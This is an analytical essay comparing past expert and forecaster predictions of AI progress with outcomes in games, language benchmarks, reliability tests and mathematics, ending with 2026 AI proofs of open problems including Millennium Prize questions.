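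DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, combined tree search with neural networks that learned from human games and then from games against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, a result DeepMind announced in January 2016. In March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) says experts had predicted that such a win would take at least ten more years.

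In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) objected that nobody had surveyed experts properly. Rémi Coulom, who designed the leading program Crazy Stone, had said it would take a decade or more. But when Brundage asked Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing AI, in 2015, Bowling said five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year too early. His trend already included the gains from better algorithms, which Hearn's main calculation left out. But progress later slowed, and Brundage thinks an update around 2015 would probably have given a later date.

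Brundage also points to the resources behind AlphaGo. A team of 15 to 20 people built it, while one or two people at Facebook were working on a rival. The largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than earlier Go programs used, and the smallest version tested was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. Anyone who had forecast from the work of small teams therefore missed a large increase in spending as well as an advance in method. AlphaGo came earlier than most of the forecasts people remember, but it was "ten years early" only compared with the forecasts of the more pessimistic experts.

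### Seven tasks from the 2016 survey

Researchers answered the ESPAI survey in May and June 2016, just after AlphaGo's victory. Seven of its 32 narrow tasks involved playing games. The table compares the medians that Levermore scored with those in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the survey's original report, which combined answers to both wordings of the question.

| Task | Median wait in years (asked for years) | Median wait in years (both wordings) | Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore |
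|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 3 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 5 | 6 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 5 | 6.6 | No |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they had | 8.5 | 17.6 | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 8.8 | No |
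| Match a novice at a random computer game within 10 minutes | 10 | 12.4 | No |

All seven median dates in the first set have now passed, the last two in mid-2026. In the combined set, the median dates for the Go task (2034) and the random game (late 2028) are still ahead.

Levermore's scoring method implies that the researchers expected about 2.7 of the seven tasks to be achieved by early 2022, while Levermore counted one. The shortfall followed AlphaGo's unexpected success, but several of Levermore's verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the task.

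AI reached the poker milestone on schedule in 2019, three years after the survey, when a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. Pluribus didn't play in the World Series, where players can run out of chips. Its hands all began with full stacks, so it never had to manage a shrinking one. Levermore's "yes" is still fair, because the task was to play well enough to win, and luck decides much of any single tournament.

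Whether AI has beaten the best players of StarCraft 2, a fast war game in which each side sees only part of the map, depends on what counts as beating them. In matches DeepMind published in January 2019, its program AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each. But it could view the whole visible map at once, and one of the professionals won a rematch against a version that had to move its camera as a person does. Critics also objected that its bursts of commands were faster and more precise than a human could manage. By October 2019, a version with tighter limits on its speed and view ranked above 99.8% of active players. That would satisfy a forecast of "professional-level" play, but not one that required beating the very best players at least half the time.

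Results on the Atari tasks depend heavily on how much practice is allowed. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the standard benchmark, six years before the median date for "all Atari games". Levermore still answered no, and there are hundreds of Atari games outside the benchmark. Agent57 also trained separately on each game and needed nearly 80 billion frames for the slowest one, or about 40 years of continuous play. The other Atari task allows 20 minutes. A 2021 system called EfficientZero beat the human reference score on a typical game in a smaller benchmark of 26 after two hours of play on each, which was far less practice than Agent57 needed but six times the limit.

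If AlphaStar and Agent57 count as successes, AI had done three of the seven tasks by 2020, slightly more than the researchers expected by early 2022. The forecasts overestimated progress only if those two systems are not counted.

The Go task leaves less room for interpretation. The survey estimated that Lee Sedol had played 50,000 games in his life and that AlphaGo had played a hundred million against itself, 2,000 times as many. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed 4.9 million games to surpass the version that beat Lee, still about a hundred times Lee's total. Levermore's "no" in 2023 came before either median date, so it didn't by itself show that the researchers had been too optimistic.

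Angry Birds is the clearest overshoot of the seven. The game is simple: players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult. The task requires a program to beat the best players on levels it hasn't seen. The researchers expected this by 2020 at the latest, but Levermore judged that no program had managed it by February 2023, which puts the pace ratio below about 0.6. Lack of effort may be part of the explanation, since a win at Angry Birds would bring a lab far less prestige than one at Go. If no leading lab seriously tried the task, it may still have been feasible.

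The same doubt applies to limits on practice, since a company that wants the strongest Go program has no reason to stop training after 50,000 games. But researchers have worked hard on learning Atari games quickly, and there too the results that came early were the ones that allowed enormous amounts of practice.

### Games that models were not trained to play

In the random-game task, a system can train on other games first, but then has only ten minutes to reach a novice's level at a new one. In 2016 this seemed to require a specialised game-playing system. Ten years later, the obvious candidates are general-purpose models that learned mostly from text and images.

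In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made two predictions about such models on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The model could not be specially trained for the game and could use only general-purpose software to connect to the controls. Cotra gave about a 20% chance to a much harder feat, winning as often as a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a then unreleased strategy card game. For this prediction, the model could practise the game but could not have trained on guides to it.

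Cotra scored both predictions in mid-August, again on Planned Obsolescence. In May, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, taking about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, the company's newer model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, which Cotra thought was close to the time a ten-year-old would need. Cotra therefore counted the first milestone as reached, more than four months before the deadline.

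Cotra went further and argued that Claude learned the game more efficiently than a child, because a child's brain does far more computation. That comparison is less reliable, because estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough and Cotra's figures leave out the computation used to train the model. People have also been writing guides to Pokémon Red since it came out in 1996, and a model that has read them starts with knowledge that a child new to the game doesn't have.

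Slay the Spire 2 is a better test of learning because it is new, and models still played it poorly in August. One project built software specifically for the game, which gave its agents more help than Cotra's forecast allowed. They won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty setting and none of 21 at a setting two levels higher. Epoch AI got better results on the original Slay the Spire, but Cotra understood that these were also far below the best human play, even though much more had been written about that game.

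Cotra had also changed the test slightly. The January forecast compared AI with "a top player", while the August version specified a top player who had been playing for 50 hours. That is probably an easier standard, but the models were still well short of it.

Both results fit Cotra's probabilities, though two forecasts are too few to judge calibration. They also fit the older record. Programs that could practise for the equivalent of decades or centuries reached professional level at StarCraft and Atari sooner than the median researcher expected. Learning an unfamiliar game as fast as a good human player has taken longer, and as of August 2026 the best general-purpose models still couldn't learn Slay the Spire 2 that fast.

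## Language and tests of knowledge

The AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey forecast progress on everyday language tasks fairly well. Forecasters made their large errors in 2021 and 2022, when they expected much lower scores on written tests than language models soon achieved. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

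### Seven language tasks from the 2016 survey

Between 27 and 43 researchers gave a forecast for each of these tasks, so every median comes from a small group. The waits are counted from mid-2016.

| Task | Median wait in years (asked for years) | Median wait in years (both wordings) | Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators | 6 | 8.2 | No | Unclear |
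| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 7 | 8 | No | Very probably achieved |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 7 | 9.6 | No | Achieved |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 10 | 7.8 | Yes | Achieved |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 10 | 9 | No | Unclear |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 10 | 9.8 | Yes | Achieved, if some errors are allowed |
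| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 33 | No | Not due |

Six of the seven median dates have now passed. Asterisk dates two of those six tasks, transcription and open-ended questions, to 2022, about four years earlier than the researchers who named years expected.

The verdict on transcription was a close call. In the discussion *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, one commenter planned to count the task as failed because AI was not close to the best human transcribers. Another replied that the question only required the level of a typical person. The evidence was Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI, its developer, described as "very close" to human-level accuracy in English. The task also included a variety of accents and a noisy room, so a strict judge might put the date somewhat later.

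AI became able to write a high-school essay either on time or about three years early, depending on which researchers' answers one uses. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI couldn't yet do it, but Asterisk put the achievement in 2023. That was the median year for researchers who named years, while the combined median in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* is 2026.

Under either wording of the question, translation was forecast to arrive by 2024. The system only has to match someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for most types of text and most popular languages. Today's leading models very probably meet this standard, though it's hard to say when they first did. If Levermore's "no" was right and they have met it by now, the pace ratio is between about 0.7 and 1, so the researchers' forecast was on time or somewhat too optimistic.

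Experts expected telephone banking first, in 2022 among those who named years, and Levermore judged that date too early. It is harder to tell by how much, because the task includes "without annoying customers more than humans", which only a trial with real callers could show. Reading aloud is also hard to judge, because the recording has to fool an expert listener, which takes a blind test. Its median date passed only in 2025 or 2026, so even if AI still can't do this, the forecast would be only a small miss.

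The bestseller isn't forecast until the 2040s, so it can't yet count as an overshoot. An early success would also be hard to recognise, because the task is to write a book "good enough" to make the list, and sales depend on publicity and the author's name as well as the writing.

### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and these forecasts look much less accurate. The median respondent expected AI to answer open-ended factual questions well by 2027, and questions with no definite answer, such as "What causes the demographic transition?", by 2032. Asterisk's judges ruled that ChatGPT did both when it came out three months later. The two forecasts have pace ratios of about 20 and 40.

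A 2023 Asterisk article counts nine of the 32 tasks as having happened earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none later. None could have counted as later, because the earliest of the respondents' median dates was 2024. Their probabilities are better evidence, because they had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If all 32 tasks had a 10% chance, we would expect about three to have happened.

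AI had already done some of the nine tasks before the survey began. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a completed task, and so thought they had misunderstood the question. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the tasks ChatGPT was the first to do, since no AI had done those when they answered.

Asterisk suggests that respondents choose a number of years according to how hard a task sounds, whatever the year. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical task's median date moved about three years later, halfway between not moving at all, as it would if respondents kept to the same date, and moving six years, as it would if they kept to the same number of years. If respondents did answer according to how hard a task sounded, the researchers surveyed in 2016 deserve less credit for their accuracy on language, because they would have answered "about ten years" for a medium-hard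 task in any year, and that happened to be roughly right in 2016.

### One contest, four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began a contest that allows a more exact comparison between domains. On the forecasting platform Hypermind, 60 to 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions and competed for prizes.

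Two of the benchmarks were written tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from high school to professional level. The other two tested vision. In Something Something v2 a program has to recognise what is happening in a video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 uses small pictures that someone has altered slightly to make a program misclassify them. These were the results after the first year:

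| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The forecasters predicted scores that were too low on three benchmarks and too high on the fourth. The MATH and MMLU scores fell outside their 90% intervals, so the forecasters had also been overconfident. The two vision scores fell inside the intervals.

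The size of the MATH error depended on a coincidence. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva system, on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the error would still have shown up a year later. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the forecasters had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and the record had reached 69.6% by June 2023.

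Low effort is one possible explanation, since the average payout was only about $20 a question. Hypermind's software also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities, which may have contributed to the MMLU miss. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a second MATH forecast without that limit. They still underestimated progress, as the score Minerva reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

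The Hypermind forecasters could revise their forecasts before the second year. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU accuracy in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt wrote at the time that this seemed too low, because combining two existing systems would already give about 74.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4 then set the record, and Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* lists a result of 86.4%. This was again far outside the forecasters' range, though their second-year range for MATH included the actual result.

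Steinhardt had done no better in 2021, when the contestants' forecast of just over 50% on MATH by 2025 struck him as surprisingly high. After seeing the first results, he published his own forecasts for 2023. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecasts for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The Metaculus community did about as well. Two questions are a very small sample, but most of the reasons Steinhardt had written down also held up. For instance, he expected MMLU scores to rise because general-purpose models would improve, rather than because anyone would design a system for that test.

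By January 2026, language models scored above 90% on MMLU, which left little room to tell the best ones apart, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

Progress on the altered pictures was slower. *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a leaderboard for this kind of test. The top two entries, at 71.07% and 70.69%, are both conference papers from 2023, so the level forecasters expected by June 2022 arrived about a year late.

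The same people made all four forecasts at the same time, so a difference in skill or general optimism can't explain why the errors ran in different directions. The forecasters expected too little of language models and slightly too much of robust image recognition. The evidence that they underestimated language models is much stronger, because the 3.8-point overestimate for image recognition is within the normal range of error. But the two large misses are not fully independent, since both came from the rapid improvement of large language models.

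### Two tests in the 2022 tournament

The XPT included MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, in which the system answers questions about long passages. Participants made their forecasts about a year after the Hypermind contest began, and many could have known how far off the first forecasts had been. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress.

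Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on language and knowledge tests. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, experts gave the actual outcome a 25% chance and superforecasters gave it 7.2%. Both groups did better on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, where experts gave the actual outcome a 43.5% chance and superforecasters gave it 20.1%.

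The superforecasters' upper limits were also too low. They had named an MMLU score for 2024 that they thought had only a 5% chance of being beaten. According to Steinhardt's comparison, by August 2023 the Metaculus community put that chance at about 50%, and the chance of beating the domain experts' equivalent limit at about 30%. This compares one forecast with another, but the Metaculus forecasters had an extra year of news, including GPT-4.

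In a comment on Steinhardt's post, a participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they learned GPT-4's score "many months before the public". So while most participants were estimating what AI might do by 2024, a company already had a system that would beat many of their forecasts. Part of their error was therefore in underestimating what AI could already do.

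### A virology test

Forecasters misjudged current AI capabilities again a few years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of written questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

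*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% overall and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions. SecureBio, the research organisation that developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, found that models had begun to overtake experts about a year earlier. Beating individual experts is easier than matching the best team, so these results don't prove that the milestone had already passed when the forecasters answered. But the forecasters had clearly underestimated what models could already do.

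This is a striking miss, but in 2025 only early arrivals could be checked. The study covered thirteen possible AI capabilities, and most experts put the likely dates between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that one had arrived and a second probably had. The virology result shows that experts can be wrong by five years about a test in their own field, but it can't show that their forecasts were too late on average across all thirteen.

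### How reliable the answers are

All these forecasts were about average scores, and a high average can hide two weaknesses. One is guessing. MMLU offers four answers to each question, so a model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score on average

$$0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.85$$

MMLU gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. In ordinary use, a confident wrong answer can do more harm than admitting ignorance. Even a perfect forecast of MMLU scores would not have predicted how often models would answer confidently when they didn't know.

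The other weakness is inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four. Each group has one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variations, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

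Some of that fall is simple arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four right in a row is

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89$$

The lower figure reflects how quickly a small error rate adds up more than it reflects a hidden inability. For someone who relies on a model hundreds of times a week, this accumulation matters more than whether the model scores 96% or 98%.

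The exam probably overstates how often models fail at simple language tasks. Its designers looked for questions where a leading model's failure would be surprising, so the questions are a poor sample of everyday requests. And 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these problems than with text and symbols.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a study of AI agents that interpret decades of satellite images, found the same pattern on harder material. Each model answered 226 questions three times. The six leading models were each right on some tries and wrong on others for 11 to 28 questions, or about 5% to 12%. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, was inconsistent on 100. Better models are more consistent, but even the best ones sometimes fail at a question they can answer.

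Critics of language models, including Gary Marcus, had long warned that the models would keep making elementary mistakes. They were right, but their warning was too general to compare with a measured error rate. The surveys and contests mostly had no questions about how often models would make such mistakes. Their questions were about the best score by some date, or whether a leading lab could do a task at all, and a system can pass both tests while failing one time in twenty.

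Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected more progress on altered pictures than occurred. This is the closest thing to a dated, numerical forecast of reliability, but it covers only one benchmark, which measures how well models resist deliberate tricks, not whether they can repeat a correct answer.

Reliability also affects the verdicts on the 2016 survey. One task was to answer "any" easily searchable open-ended question better than an expert with internet access, and researchers expected AI to do this by 2026. If "any" means nearly all, AI did it in 2022, four years early. If it means every one, AI probably still hasn't done it, and the forecast was too optimistic.

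## Mathematics

Forecasters have underestimated AI in mathematics by more years than in any other field. In 2016 the median AI researcher expected AI to take about 50 years to prove theorems fit for the top journals, and it took about ten. But some one-year forecasts were almost exactly right, and the largest gaps are weaker evidence than they look.

### Contest problems

The easiest of these tests is MATH, the set of competition problems used in the 2021 forecasting contest. The contestants expected a record score of about 52% by June 2025. The record had reached 94.8% by January 2025, according to a resolved Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). XPT participants, forecasting in 2022, also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that domain experts gave the actual outcome a 21.4% chance and superforecasters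 9.3%.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is harder, because contestants must write full proofs. They get six problems over two 4.5-hour sessions. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. The XPT's domain experts had given that result an 8.6% chance, and its superforecasters 2.3%.

Two prominent thinkers on AI risk had publicly disagreed about the same event. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, put it at 16% or more. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out beforehand how much the result should count. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky's forecast would have been twice as good as his:

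$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2$$

If AI had failed, Christiano's forecast would have been better by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. He also said a gold medal might raise his estimated chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

Yudkowsky won, and Christiano confirmed the result. But both had thought gold unlikely, so their Brier scores on this one question are poor: 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. That forecast looks better, since neither of the 2025 systems solved that year's hardest problem.

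Christiano admitted that his reasons for giving a low probability were thin. He had never worked in the field, there was almost no trend to extend, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving. He relied mainly on an intuition that the hardest Olympiad problems, especially the unusual ones, would be very hard for machines. A former silver medallist replied that a gold medal might not require solving those problems, because a program could solve most geometry problems by algebra and might get lucky with the others.

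Forecasts made closer to the event were better. On Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), the median forecast from 21 forecasters was December 2025. Models reached gold in July 2025, the same year as the median forecast, but they were not yet public and so didn't settle the question.

The 2025 result was also a smaller advance than it seemed. Epoch AI argued that five of that year's problems were easy to medium by Olympiad standards and the sixth was extremely hard. AI could already solve the easier kind, so the new systems had mainly become more reliable. In July 2026, AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect Olympiad scores.

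Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, was one of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Among researchers who answered by naming years, the median forecast for this was 2051, 35 years away. Systems that get perfect Olympiad scores and solve research problems can very probably do it. If they could do so by July 2026, the pace ratio is at least 3.5.

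### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. Two groups forecast scores on it in 2025, with very different results.

Respondents to AI Digest's survey gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI put the result at 40.7%. The record was 2% when the survey opened, though OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 24%.

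The LEAP panel expected much slower progress. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd made this forecast after the Olympiad gold, but the figure for the end of 2026 was still lower than what AI Digest's respondents had expected for the end of 2025. The score passed 32% a year early and had reached 94% by September 2026.

Expecting advanced AI soon does not seem to explain why the AI Digest group did better. Half of the group thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030, but Epoch AI found that respondents who gave later dates did about as well across the survey as those who gave earlier ones, and if anything slightly better.

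Todd gives two reasons for the miss. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd had also failed to appreciate that going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Rising from 2% to 40.7% took more than four doublings, while rising from there to 94% took only a little more than one. This measure stops working near 100%, but it shows why a low score can be a poor guide to how far away a high one is.

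### Forecasts about unsolved problems

Olympiad and FrontierMath problems have known answers. Most forecasters expected it to be a long time before AI could solve important unsolved problems. Several forecasts were about the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

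| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | Mid-2016 | Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50% by 2066 |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | Solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | Solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem | About 10% by 2027, 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
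| LEAP superforecasters | 2025 | The same | 20.5% by 2030 |

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP research, explained his forecast of 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. One reason for low numbers was that the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been around for roughly a century on average and only one had been solved. He also thought they required long, deep thought, so contest results were weak evidence of whether AI could solve them. But he knew that problems people find hard can be easy for machines.

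The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At the beginning of 2025, Hassabis said the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem, which later press coverage suggested was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Hassabis's estimate turned out to be close, with a pace ratio of about 0.9, although a different company was the first to solve such a problem.

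Todd gave a Millennium Prize solution only a 7% chance by December 2027, expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing original insight. Research results from 2025 gave this view some support. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians trying the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work.

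Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected much more. Todd credits him with predicting the coming wave of results in July 2025, a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

The best-known forecast that proved too optimistic is Herbert Simon's. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. If the first such proof dates from 2026, the pace ratio is about 0.14. Counting an earlier computer proof would raise the ratio, but nobody thinks a computer had proved such a theorem by 1967.

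### The results of 2026

In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged AI to be at about "the level of a contest problem", according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. By May, the newsletter considered this out of date. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026).

Even then, many people thought AI was far from solving the hardest problems. In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a known result on a related question, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On 28 August, Schneier and Rafi wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

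Eleven days later OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations give an infinite speed. The paper announced a proof that it can.

The proof built on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows, or layers, so that the total had a singularity. But adding the layers also made the force driving the fluid irregular, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. OpenAI's system found a way to keep it smooth.

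About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at a cost of several million dollars. Another model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had tried the system on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. The model had been in training only since late August, so outside forecasters could not have known about it. The people who did know were surprised too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

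On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the AI fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. It used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

One of the October results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis itself is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that every zero of the function in a certain strip lies exactly on the middle line:

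$$\zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } 0 < \mathrm{Re}(s) < 1 \implies \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the much weaker claim that the zeros all lie at least some fixed distance from the edges of the strip. Even so, the mathematician Tim Santens had thought a proof of it was "complete science fiction", as he wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

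Six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and that it proves exactly the statement number theorists had already vetted. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

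People contributed very different amounts to these results. Most of the October solutions came from a single prompt, while Alpöge guided Claude for months, according to a Quanta article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). LEAP's question allows for substantial help from AI, so either kind of result could qualify, but the 2016 survey asked when AI would routinely choose and prove publishable theorems on its own. The October results meet most of those conditions, but people chose the problems. Without that condition, the pace ratio is about 5.

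### How much of the miss survives a full count

Counting only the milestones that AI has reached makes forecasters look too cautious, and forecasts with distant median dates suffer most from this. Suppose a forecaster thinks success is equally likely in every year until it happens, and puts the median $m$ years away. The chance of success within $t$ years is then

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{t/m}$$

For the 2016 forecast about theorems, $m$ is 50 and $t$ is about 10, which gives a 13% chance of arriving that early. For the 2024 forecast about a problem of Millennium Prize rank, $m$ is about 29 and $t$ is 1.7, which gives 4%. A forecaster with 25 milestones like the second should expect one to arrive that early. The second forecast's pace ratio of about 17 makes the researchers look far worse than a single 4% event justifies. Many of them probably thought success was less likely in the first few years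 than later, in which case the result was more surprising than the 4% suggests.

The 2016 survey doesn't settle the matter either, because only four of its 32 tasks had median forecasts of more than ten years, which is too few to show much. Two of those four were the Putnam and the theorems. AI has probably done the Putnam task and has done most of the theorem task, which is more than the researchers would have expected by now.

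The XPT's Olympiad question has a similar weakness. Forecasters had to name a year, so the question could be included in the 2025 results only because AI had already succeeded. Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed on a deadline, so there would have been a result to report whether or not AI succeeded. The MATH forecasts and AI Digest's FrontierMath forecast also had fixed dates. These fixed-date forecasts avoid the bias, and they were far too low on MATH, too low on Olympiad gold and right on FrontierMath. Forecasters therefore still underestimated progress on contest problems.

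The best check on progress in unsolved problems is a list that includes those still open. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at the top 100. In the previous six months, 32 had been resolved, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four, and the average was fewer than one a year, or at most about half a problem in six months. Selective listing can't explain a more than sixtyfold increase, because the list includes the 68 problems that remain open.

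AI did more than find counterexamples to general claims, which is the easier job. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

AI still fails at most of the problems people give it. OpenAI's system solved one of six Millennium Prize problems in September, and the October results came from about 4,000 attempts, with a success rate of about 9%. The successes are also not independent, because a handful of models produced most of them within a few months. The 32 resolved problems are therefore closer to one large forecasting error than to 32 separate errors.

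That one error was still large. The LEAP experts' probabilities implied a median date in the 2030s for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one in 2026, at least four years earlier than that and only about a year after the experts answered. This is better evidence that experts underestimated AI progress than the gaps of 28 and 40 years in the ESPAI forecasts.

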